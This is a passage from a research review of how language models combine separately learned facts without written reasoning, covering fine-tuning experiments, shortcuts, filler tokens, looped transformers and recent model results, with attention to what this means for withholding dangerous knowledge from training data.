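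Random placement would get the order right about half the time. Suppose a model with L layers puts each fact in one layer at random. The first fact then comes before the second with probability (L − 1)/2L, which is 48% for the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. Extra copies improve the odds. If the model has k copies of the first fact and m copies of the second, the order is unworkable only when every copy of the second fact comes before every copy of the first. Ignoring ties, the probability of a workable order is

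$$1 - \frac{k!\,m!}{(k+m)!}$$

With two copies of each fact, this is 1 − 4/24, or about 83%. If storage order were the only obstacle, direct accuracy should therefore have been around 50% or higher. It was at chance, so something else must have been stopping the models, although a wrong order could still have contributed.

Balesni and colleagues checked this by forcing the facts into the right order across the layers of Llama 3 8B. They trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 with all other layers frozen, then the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, and then trained the whole model on the two-hop questions. They ran these stages twice to limit forgetting. The loss on held-out questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

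Storage order does matter in some conditions. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) taught the model OLMo-7b new facts that it could join to facts it already knew. When they fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could use a new fact as the first of the two facts but not as the second. Fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite effect. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the layers, and they found it stored each new fact in both places. This may be why forcing the order had so little effect in Balesni and colleagues' experiments, since ordinary fine-tuning had probably already put a usable copy in the right place.

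### A bridge entity learned as an output

A model might also fail because it never finds the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues tried to correct this with an extra loss, applied at layer 10 to the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity (such as "Russ's spouse", where the spouse is Hay). One version trained the internal state at that point to predict the word "Hay", and the other trained it to resemble the vector that represents "Hay" as an input word. Neither raised direct accuracy.

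The extra loss fell to zero on the triplets with worked examples but stayed near chance on the held-out ones. The models had apparently memorised which bridge entity went with each practised question, without learning to find one for a new question. So the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model that has found Hay can then find Showing. Balesni and colleagues also point out that neither version required the later layers to do anything with the bridge entity.

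Their own hypothesis is that the model learns to represent Hay separately as an output and as an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" gives the model an internal state that makes "Hay" likely as the next word. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do when "Hay" is a word in the input. To answer directly, the model must use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, but nothing in the training loss requires the two representations of Hay to match.

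The table model used earlier to explain the reversal failure shows this mismatch in its most extreme form. Training raises the entry for Teo in Mara's row and the entry for Lisbon in Teo's row. Teo is a column in one case and a row in the other, and the model has no operation that leads from the column to the row. If it writes the name down, however, it can read Teo's row at the next step. The probability of reaching Lisbon in two steps is

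$$\sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{Mara})\,P(\text{Lisbon} \mid v)$$

Suppose there are 100 tokens, each trained link has probability 90%, and the other 99 tokens in each row share the remaining 10% equally. The route through Teo alone then contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% to the two-step probability of reaching Lisbon from Mara, while the direct probability of Lisbon after Mara is about 0.1%. A real transformer has many layers and could in principle learn to make the connection internally, so the question is whether training would lead it to do so.

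Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, looked for the mismatch in small models trained from scratch. They ran a model on the first half of a two-hop question, copied the internal state that should have represented the bridge entity, and inserted it in place of the bridge entity's name in a single-fact question. If the model treated the copied state and the name as the same thing, it would have given the answer, but it never gave the answer on questions outside the training set.

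They then added examples that map each bridge entity to itself, like the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" that Ma, Huang and colleagues used against the reversal failure. When the first facts were all of one type, several kinds of transformer now answered nearly all the unseen two-hop questions, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model needs such examples to answer two-hop questions and answers them perfectly once it has them.

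In the simple model that Lin, Chen and Xu analyse, training on the trivial examples builds a direct link from the person to the answer rather than two lookups in sequence, although no training document mentions the person and the answer together. This distinction matters little for withholding, because the model still outputs a fact that no document states. Lin, Chen and Xu suggest that pretraining already supplies something like these examples, since ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice at copying and restating names.

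### Conditions in which models do join facts

The same models that failed on separate documents succeeded, at least partly, in three easier settings.

Balesni and colleagues first put both facts of a triplet into one training document, always stating the marriage before the birthplace to avoid the reversal failure. Llama 3 8B could then answer some held-out questions directly. Adding sentences about the same couple, such as their heights and hobbies, did little harm. Putting facts about three other couples between the two facts lowered accuracy but left it above chance. With ten other couples, only the loss was still better than chance.

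This result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem, because training can link Russ and Showing directly when they occur in the same document. Balesni and colleagues think this is probably what happened. A model that had merely linked Russ with every city in his document would also have beaten chance. Still, a developer who withholds "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" should not count on the model failing to produce that fact if a retained document discusses both the marriage and the spouse's birthplace.

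Another test used no fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, along with ten irrelevant triplets in random order. Llama 3 8B again answered some questions directly. Stronger models do this reliably. *ImplicitHop* (2026) shows this for 15 open models, which are much worse at joining facts from memory.

The exception that matters most for withholding is a question that combines one invented fact with one real one. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets of about 20 facts each, linking fictional people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, so they could ask it who created Nadia's favourite language. No document had mentioned Nadia and Odersky together.

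After fine-tuning, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts. When a question named the real entity, the model answered correctly about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly, roughly a third of what it could have scored by joining every pair of facts it knew. This score varied widely between kinds of entity. But a shortcut cannot explain a score clearly above chance in this setup, so the experiment shows that a language model can join two separately learned facts in a single forward pass.

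It also rules out the simplest account of the earlier failure, that fine-tuning stores facts in a form no other fact can connect to, because the fact about Nadia was fine-tuned and did connect. A fine-tuned fact can also come second. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt taught OLMo-7b that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and the model became better at completing "The mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple is". They measured how highly the model ranked the right name among the possible answers, which is a more lenient test than producing it. The models failed when both facts were fine-tuned, and in that case the bridge entity was invented as well. Tokyo and Scala appear in a great many pretraining documents, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as its subject, while Hay was only a name attached to two facts.

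Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, examined why models still miss two-thirds of the possible answers when the bridge entity is real. Most of the work concerns edited facts. For example, a model learns by fine-tuning that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then has to name the head of state of that person's country. The fine-tuned models often named the old country's head of state. In 25% to 56% of their errors, they answered with the bridge entity itself, which is "Japan" in this example.

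Shi inserted internal states at different depths and found that models begin the second lookup in their early-to-middle layers. Supplying the bridge entity in those layers largely restored the answer, but supplying it in the late layers did not. Shi then compared the fine-tuned model's state at the phrase "her country of citizenship" with the original model's state when it processes the word "Japan". Fine-tuning had not moved the first state closer to the second. At layer 24 of 28, the state was nearer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before any fine-tuning. The model had learned to output "Japan" without representing the country as Japan at the point where the second lookup needs it.

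Shi's remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalises this distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here d is a description of the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and h_t(d) is the model's state at layer t after processing d. The target e_t(o) is the original model's state at the same layer when it processes the name of entity o in a neutral sentence. The method does not train on two-hop questions. Another term, left out here, keeps facts about other people unchanged.

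This raised Llama 3 8B's direct accuracy on Balesni and colleagues' mixed real-and-invented questions from 17% to 49%, out of a possible 67%. The two extra losses that Balesni and colleagues had tried reached 22% at best. Those losses targeted either the word to say or the raw input word, and the model's second lookup evidently uses neither. This is good evidence for the mismatch hypothesis, but the model already knew every bridge entity in Shi's tests, so there was a proper representation to aim for. An entity like Hay, which the model knows only from fine-tuning, may not have one.

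The 17% also matters in practice, because changing the loss recovered most of the missing answers without adding any new information about the world. A developer who relies on a model's failure to combine facts is therefore relying on the standard training loss, which other developers, or anyone with the model's weights, can replace.

### Facts that need a copy in the upper layers

Researchers train small models from scratch on facts about artificial worlds to test whether a model combines facts better when its training includes them all from the start. Fine-tuning experiments cannot show this.

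The best-known result of this kind is by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. Their invented world had 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts about each entity. The training data contained all 40,000 single facts, along with many two-hop facts built from 95% of them. An eight-layer transformer fitted this data in about 14,000 steps, but could then answer at most 9% of new two-hop questions. After around 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them. Researchers call such a late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

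Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training slowly favours the solution that stores fewer facts. With 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact used in them, a model that memorises everything must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts. A model that joins facts must store each single fact in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of each fact that serves as the second of two, which makes at most 80,000 in total. They found this arrangement in the model's internal states, with the bridge entity appearing around layer 5 and the second lookup taking place above it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that long training and this kind of circuit do not always occur together.

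But even after two million training steps, the model never learned to combine the remaining 5% of facts, which it had seen only individually. No training example had used those facts as the second hop, so training had not pushed the model to copy them into its upper layers.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found signs of the double copy by a different method, which was to measure how much information models of different sizes can hold. In a world of N people and R relations between them, the storage needed for two-hop questions depends on how the model answers them:

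| Method | Bits needed | For 1,000 people and 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise every two-hop answer | N R² log₂ N | 2.88 million |
| Store each fact twice and join | 2 N R log₂ N | 0.34 million |
| Store each fact once and reuse it | N R log₂ N | 0.17 million |

The last method requires rerunning the same layers, which an ordinary transformer cannot do within one forward pass. When the models answered directly, the results best fitted the double-storage row. With a chain of thought, the models seemed to store each fact only once. The evidence is indirect because it assumes that a model holds about two bits per parameter, and Johnston and colleagues could not find the bridge entity when they looked for it inside the models.

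*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that a model could use a fact as the second fact in a two-hop question only if some training question had used it in that position. Training questions that used the fact in other roles were not enough.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why learning a single fact leaves the upper layers unprepared for two-hop questions, using the same kind of model trained on the same kind of world. When the model learns "Teo works in Lisbon" as a single fact, its lower layers retrieve Lisbon by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output word. A simple linear function reproduces this step almost exactly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers instead receive Teo and must combine him with "works in" to get Lisbon. Training never required them to do this with Teo,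 so they process the bridge entity as if it were already the answer. This agrees with the errors Shi saw in much larger models, which answered "Japan" to a question about Japan's head of state.

A looped transformer runs the same layers twice, so a fact stored once is available for both lookups. Zhang and colleagues built one by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four.

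| Had two-hop training examples used the first fact? | The second fact? | Ordinary model | Looped model, symbols | Looped model, Wikidata text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Near perfect after long training | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Whether an ordinary transformer can answer a two-hop question depends on the second fact. A looped transformer can join facts it was never trained to join, so much of the protection described here could disappear if developers widely adopted such designs.

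How soon that might happen is unclear. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, also tested a looped transformer, which scored at most 1.2% on questions whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. They think the difference arose because they gave it far fewer two-hop examples, two for each practised fact instead of 7.2. They then built models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an input word. The best versions reached nearly 100% when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as real language models are, the most successful version peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending anywhere from 14% to 86%. It still recalled both single facts as it lost the ability to combine them.

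### One hundred thousand invented people

Most of these artificial worlds consist of bare symbols, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used English sentences in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They extended the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy, to allow questions about, for example, the birthday of someone's friend. For one group of people, the pretraining text also contained sentences that combine facts. The remaining people appeared only in ordinary biographies, and their friends and enemies all belonged to this second group too.

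They tried nine ways of writing the combined sentences, in English, in a structured notation or in both, and with or without naming the bridge entity. They pretrained a separate model with 124 million parameters on each version, then fine-tuned it on questions about three-quarters of the first group. With the best mixture, direct accuracy on two-hop questions was 0.76 for the remaining quarter of that group and 0.01 for the people who had only biographies. None of the nine versions raised accuracy for the biography-only group above 0.02, and a Llama-style model showed the same pattern.

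Not knowing the single facts does not explain the gap. In the best condition, the model correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about the biography-only people. If it had combined the facts it knew, and its errors on the two facts were independent, it should have correctly answered about 67% of the two-hop questions (0.82 × 0.82).

The 0.76 may partly reflect recall, because the combined sentences stated two-hop facts about these same people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations for particular people and no general method of joining facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions supports this conclusion, since it was about 0.01 even for the group with combined sentences. The 0.01 is more relevant to a developer, because withholding a fact means removing the sort of sentence that the first group had.

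When the combined sentences always named the bridge entity, two-hop accuracy was only 0.02. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Balesni and colleagues that having two facts in one document is enough for a model to answer two-hop questions. Differences in model size or in the form of the text may be responsible, but nobody has tested that directly. It is therefore uncertain how much withheld knowledge a developer exposes by leaving both facts in the same document.

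Karmim and colleagues regard practice with combined facts during pretraining as necessary for direct two-hop answers. This is too strong as a claim about the person in the question, because Nadia Hassan-Virtanen never appeared in a combined sentence and Llama 3 8B still sometimes named the creator of her favourite language. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so the experiment withheld practice with the first and second facts together, and the results don't show which omission mattered. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that it was the second fact. That would also fit Nadia's case, since web text may well contain phrases like "the creator of the language that Twitter adopted", which give a model practice at using the fact about Scala as the second step.

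### How far the failure carries over to withheld facts

None of these experiments reproduces the situation where a developer withholds "Mara's supervisor works in Lisbon" from a large model's pretraining data but keeps the two facts that imply it. Balesni and colleagues used large pretrained models but taught at least one of the facts by fine-tuning, and the models trained from scratch were tiny.

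Fine-tuning probably makes the failure look worse than it would for pretrained facts. Hay appeared in only two single facts and at most one two-hop fact, whereas Wang and colleagues' models learned to combine facts sooner when their training data had more two-hop facts per single fact. Pretraining also seems to teach models both facts and how to use them. Feng and colleagues found that a model learned to draw a type of inference only if it was trained on the facts before their implications, which gave it examples of known facts being used. A model gets many more such examples from trillions of pretraining tokens than from a short fine-tuning run on a list of marriages.

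Balesni and colleagues give some reasons to think the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts is small. Their models could use the new facts in a chain of thought, so they had learned more than the wording. The reversal failure also appears in both fine-tuned and pretrained models. These points show that fine-tuned facts are real knowledge, but such facts may still be less well connected than pretrained ones, as Shi's measurements suggest.

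Pretraining does not guarantee good connections either. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish active facts, which help a model learn something new, from inert ones, which it can only recall. They taught eleven models arbitrary labels that followed a pattern the models already knew. For example, if Paris and other places in Europe were labelled "crab", they tested whether the model gave Munich the same label. Success correlated strongly with how easily a linear classifier could read the known attribute, here the continent, from the model's internal state (0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations). This held even after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts. The task differs from answering two-hop questions, but it shows that a large model can know many facts from pretraining that it can't easily use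 to learn something new.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Karmim and colleagues found no improvement on the biography-only people between 124 million and 774 million parameters, and they argue that extra parameters cannot replace missing practice. That may be true of their artificial text, which omitted the practice by design. A large model's training data contains much more incidental practice, and they leave open whether related facts that happen to occur together in long documents could replace deliberate examples. For facts taught entirely by fine-tuning, greater size did not help within the range tested, and GPT-4o was at chance along with the models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In Shi's tests with real bridge entities, ordinary fine-tuning improved only from 30% to 38% between 7 and 14 billion parameters. For real facts in larger models, however, direct answers do seem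 to improve with scale.

The test with Nadia and Scala is probably the closest of these to a withheld fact, because it uses a real bridge entity and a second fact learned in pretraining. At the rates in that test, if a developer withheld 100 such implied facts, the model would know about 65 of the second facts and give about 20 of the withheld facts directly. The number of withheld facts it gave directly would be close to zero if the bridge entity were as obscure as Hay, known from two sentences in separate documents. Developers can seldom choose the bridge entity, since it depends on how the dangerous fact follows from harmless ones. A fact that follows through a well-known substance or a standard technique would be among the easier ones for a model to reach.

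## Two-hop and three-hop questions about real facts in larger models

Language models do better on two-hop questions when all the facts are real and well known. GPT-4 could answer a few such questions directly, and the best models of 2026 can answer most of them. Scores on real facts are harder to interpret than scores on invented ones, because shortcuts are harder to rule out.

### How shortcuts inflate the scores

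In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions about real facts that a model gets wrong even though it answers both single questions correctly. A typical question in their test asked for the capital of the country where a celebrity was born. Karmim and colleagues note that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

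A model can take two shortcuts on such a question. It may have seen the celebrity and the capital in the same document, which is likely if the celebrity was born there. It may also guess a common answer, since "the United States" is often correct when a question ends with "in the country of", whoever the question is about. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched a public training corpus for the people and answers in Press's questions. At least one document mentioned both the person and the answer for 85% of the questions, and for all of the questions about capitals.

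Yang and colleagues then built a test designed to rule out both shortcuts. They generated about 100,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and dropped any whose first and last items appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232. To catch guessing, they asked each question again with the key item removed, so that a question about Scarlett Johansson's birth year mentioned only "the person". If a model still gave the right answer, they did not count that question for that model. A model's score is the share of two-hop questions it answers correctly among those where it knows both facts.

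Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o 7.6% when answering directly. GPT-4o scored 92.8% with a chain of thought. When Yang and colleagues tested the same types of question without any of the precautions, direct scores were about three times as high.

GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 go through a year, so the low overall scores almost entirely reflect performance on years, while the country score rests on at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining text more often presents facts about countries together or in combination. Ordinary text often mentions the national anthem of someone's home country, but rarely the Nobel laureate of the year someone was born. This explanation fits the experiments on small models in which a fact could serve as the second step only if training had already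 used it that way.

The filter may also make the test too hard. People who never appear in the same document as the answer tend to be obscure, and a model may have learned the facts about them less well.

The best evidence against shortcuts comes from OLMo 7B. Its complete training data is public, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that no training sequence mentioned the first and last items together. For 110 questions, the model could recall both single facts at some point in training, and it answered 13 of these questions directly at some point. In 12 of those 13 cases, it had learned the single facts first. Even a fairly small model can therefore sometimes combine facts from pretraining, but it did so for only about one question in nine.

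### Greenblatt's test

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on questions linked mostly by numbers. Each question starts with a fact that is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. That number identifies a second fact, such as the US state that was the 35th to join the union or the person who won an award in a given year. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall 37, work out 1937 and recall the winner, without writing anything before the name. A three-hop question adds another step, such as recalling the day of the month on which the winner was born.

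Greenblatt chose largely unrelated facts, so a model was unlikely to have seen the first and last items together, though unlike Yang and colleagues, he didn't search a training corpus to check. He also designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Many of his questions go through a year, which was the hardest kind of bridge entity in Yang and colleagues' test, so his higher scores do not come from choosing easy bridge entities.

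He also tested whether filler tokens help. After the question, the prompt counted from 1 to 300, and the model then had to answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an earlier maths test, told the model that the numbers were there to give it extra space to process the problem.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
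|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, managed 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four-hop questions every model was at or near chance.

Missing knowledge does not explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing.

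The drop at four hops is steeper than the earlier scores would predict. If each extra hop succeeded 60% of the time, as the first one did for Gemini 3 Pro, the model would answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. It would answer about 22% of four-hop questions, but it answered almost none. The comparison is rough because the longer questions use somewhat different facts. Still, it suggests that the model lacks the capacity for a fourth step, rather than just losing some accuracy at each one.

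The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are the least certain, because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply and marking an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The service he used to reach the model might have failed to pass on some of the reasoning, and he put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that was reasoning should have answered many of them.

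The questions also come from a small number of templates. When Greenblatt used only the facts he considered best known, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because the smaller set left out award winners, which Gemini is unusually good at recalling. Opus 4 also beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

### Gao's prediction

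In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He posted two test questions on Manifold, a prediction market, and asked whether a model could answer them by 2026.

The first asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts. This question is easier than a true two-hop question because the model can look up both numbers at the same time.

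The second asked which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum, 82, is a bridge entity that the model needs before it can find the element. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

A model can get one question right by luck, so Greenblatt also wrote many more of each kind. On questions that asked for a sum, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When the models had to use the sum to identify an element, they scored 36.0% and 7.3%.

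Greenblatt concluded that Gao was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes. The first result is clear, but the second depends on how strictly one reads the market's terms. They specified a setting that makes a model always pick its most probable next token, and with that setting Gemini kept including reasoning in its replies. Greenblatt had to allow slight randomness and discard the replies that contained reasoning, and Gemini was then right eight times out of eight. He also gave it 20 worked examples, which the terms were probably not meant to allow. One of the markets was still open in September 2026, at 68%.

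### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to answer considerably longer questions directly. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026) compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, many of them newly invented. Subramani ran each prompt at least 20 times per model and checked that OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. Astra never did worse than Sol.

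Four of the prompts show how accuracy changes with the number of steps. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the prompts differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 3 | 100% | 30% |
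| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| By the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra may have skipped steps on some of the questions it got right. Few inventors have an international airport named after them, so a model might find the inventor without working out the city. The large effect of the geography's wording on accuracy is evidence against this, because the wording should hardly matter if the model skips the city. The 20% in the last row is weak evidence, because a random guess among elements 4 to 10 would be right about 14% of the time.

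Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can handle four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly rare, while Sol can handle two or three. The test was informal, used prompts chosen by hand, and left out Anthropic's models because it is hard to stop them from reasoning.

Astra did even better in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, where it made no mistakes on a lookup task with up to ten hops. The post lists this task under abstract reasoning, so it may not require the model to recall facts from training. Greenblatt had already found that following links between facts is much easier when the prompt supplies them. When he put tables of all the possible facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. These models seem to struggle mainly with recalling several facts one after another.

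### How much fits into one forward pass

Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the layer below, and looking up a fact takes several layers. If a model has L layers and each lookup takes ℓ of them, the model can do at most L/ℓ lookups in a row in one forward pass. A model with 60 layers that uses 15 per lookup could do four, provided that each fact is stored in the layers where the model needs it.

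Filler tokens do not raise this limit in an ordinary transformer. The model runs every filler token through all its layers, and each layer can use results from earlier tokens, but only those computed in lower layers. In the 60-layer example, 300 filler tokens add 300 × 60 = 18,000 layer computations, but the longest chain of steps that each depend on the previous one is still 60.

Writing out steps increases the number of layers a computation can pass through in series. Each word the model writes becomes input to the bottom layer, so the next step can use all 60 layers again. After three written words, the longest series can be 4 × 60 = 240 layers.

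Filler tokens do provide more computation in parallel. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for this in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to give the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. Adding dots or numbers after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet processed the question.

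The researchers then read the models' internal states at the filler dots by converting the state at any layer directly into the word it makes most likely. When DeepSeek V3 was adding two facts, such as two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the earliest dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

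To check that the model uses these states, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question into another, using questions that add a given number to a single recalled fact. Before the copying, the first question's answer typically ranked 96th among the model's predictions for the second question. Afterwards it typically ranked 11th, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases.

They also compared filler with written reasoning on chains of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%. With filler, the intermediate results appeared at the same relative depths as in a direct answer but were spread over more positions, while with written reasoning each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. This would be expected if filler widens the computation without making it deeper.

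### Why larger models do better

Larger models usually have more layers, but that can't fully explain Astra's performance. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The same post tests models on long series of small calculations that they must do without writing out the steps. In the first version of the test, Astra could handle about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 and four times as many as Sol. Some of this advantage came from statistical tricks, but Astra was still about three times better than any other model on versions designed to prevent them.

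So Astra must do more in each layer. A larger model may have learned its facts better and need fewer layers to retrieve them, or it may store copies of a fact at more depths. Yang and colleagues did find that models that had learned more single facts were somewhat better at combining them, but the effect of size in their test was small, with GPT-4o scoring 6.7 percentage points higher than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

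Another possible explanation is that Astra reuses its layers. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that it is a looped transformer, the design that let small models combine facts they had never practised combining. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited Astra's use of looping. Subramani suspects that even a little looping helps a lot, because it gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent in general, but Subramani thinks this explains little.

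Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation, just as adding ordinary layers does. Both add depth, but reusing layers also lets the model try again to retrieve facts stored in lower layers, which an ordinary extra layer does not.

Some looped designs could also remove the depth limit. If the early layers at one token can read the results of late layers at the previous token, the longest series of dependent steps grows with the length of the text. Filler tokens would then allow more lookups in a row as well as more in parallel. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises this possibility for Astra, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the design to determine whether it applies.

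### Finding the bridge entity inside a model

If a model really combines two facts, the bridge entity should appear in its internal states. Brauer and colleagues summarise two 2024 studies that looked for it. In the first, an earlier paper led by Yang, models given "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" seemed to identify the singer internally. The evidence that they then used his identity to find his mother was weaker.

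The second study, *Hopping Too Late* by Biran and colleagues, located the first lookup in the early layers and the second in later ones. When they took internal states from late layers and inserted them into earlier layers of the same model, up to 66% of its wrong answers became correct. In those cases the model had apparently completed the first lookup, but too late to use the layers that contained the next fact.

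In longer questions, the final answer can appear in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. They copied internal states into a separate prompt and checked which names the model then produced. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared in an earlier layer than the answer, as expected. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer could be read at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge entity, read at the name the question starts from, appeared only at layer 5.6.

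Liu and colleagues interpret this as broad recall, in which the early layers retrieve many facts related to the words in the question, including some from later hops, and deeper layers select among them. They compare the early recall to intuition and find that it matters more in weaker models and on longer questions.

This early recall looks much like a shortcut. By Liu and colleagues' counts, Llama 3 8B answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it could recall each fact separately. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, was near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. The most likely reason for the gap is that Liu and colleagues' questions link closely related facts, which may have appeared together in training data, while Greenblatt's link unrelated ones. An answer that appears before the bridge entity is therefore poor evidence that the model has combined facts.

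### Well-known facts and rare ones

A developer can no longer count on models failing to combine facts as well known as the ones Greenblatt tested. If 100 withheld facts each followed from two such facts, then at the rates he measured, GPT-4 would give about 10 of them directly, and Gemini 3 Pro would give 60 with filler tokens, which anyone writing a prompt can add. Longer chains offered more protection until recently, but Astra's results suggest that a third or fourth step may no longer be enough.

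These results are much weaker evidence about rare facts. Atomic numbers and Oscar winners appear on many web pages in many different contexts, whereas a fact about a specialised laboratory method may appear in only a few papers, always in much the same role. Rare facts may therefore behave more like the invented facts in Balesni and colleagues' experiments, which the tested models could not combine directly when the facts came from separate documents.

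Longer chains of rare facts should be even harder. Karmim and colleagues cite research in which models learned to answer questions with more hops, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

Filtering may add to this difficulty, because removing documents about a dangerous topic also removes much of the text that would have trained the model to use the related facts together. If a few of those facts survive in other documents, the model may learn them but be unable to combine them in a direct answer. This effect offers less protection when the second fact belongs to general chemistry or biology, which the filter isn't meant to remove.

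## Inferring a hidden fact from many scattered documents

Language models can be better at inferring a fact from thousands of weak clues than at combining two plain statements. The main evidence is *Connecting the Dots*, in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues hid a city's identity and four other kinds of fact among such clues. The paper is also the strongest laboratory evidence against the thesis that withholding knowledge works better in practice than in theory.

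### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer questions about each city's distance and direction from other places. One answer was that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. No document gave a coded city's real name or country.

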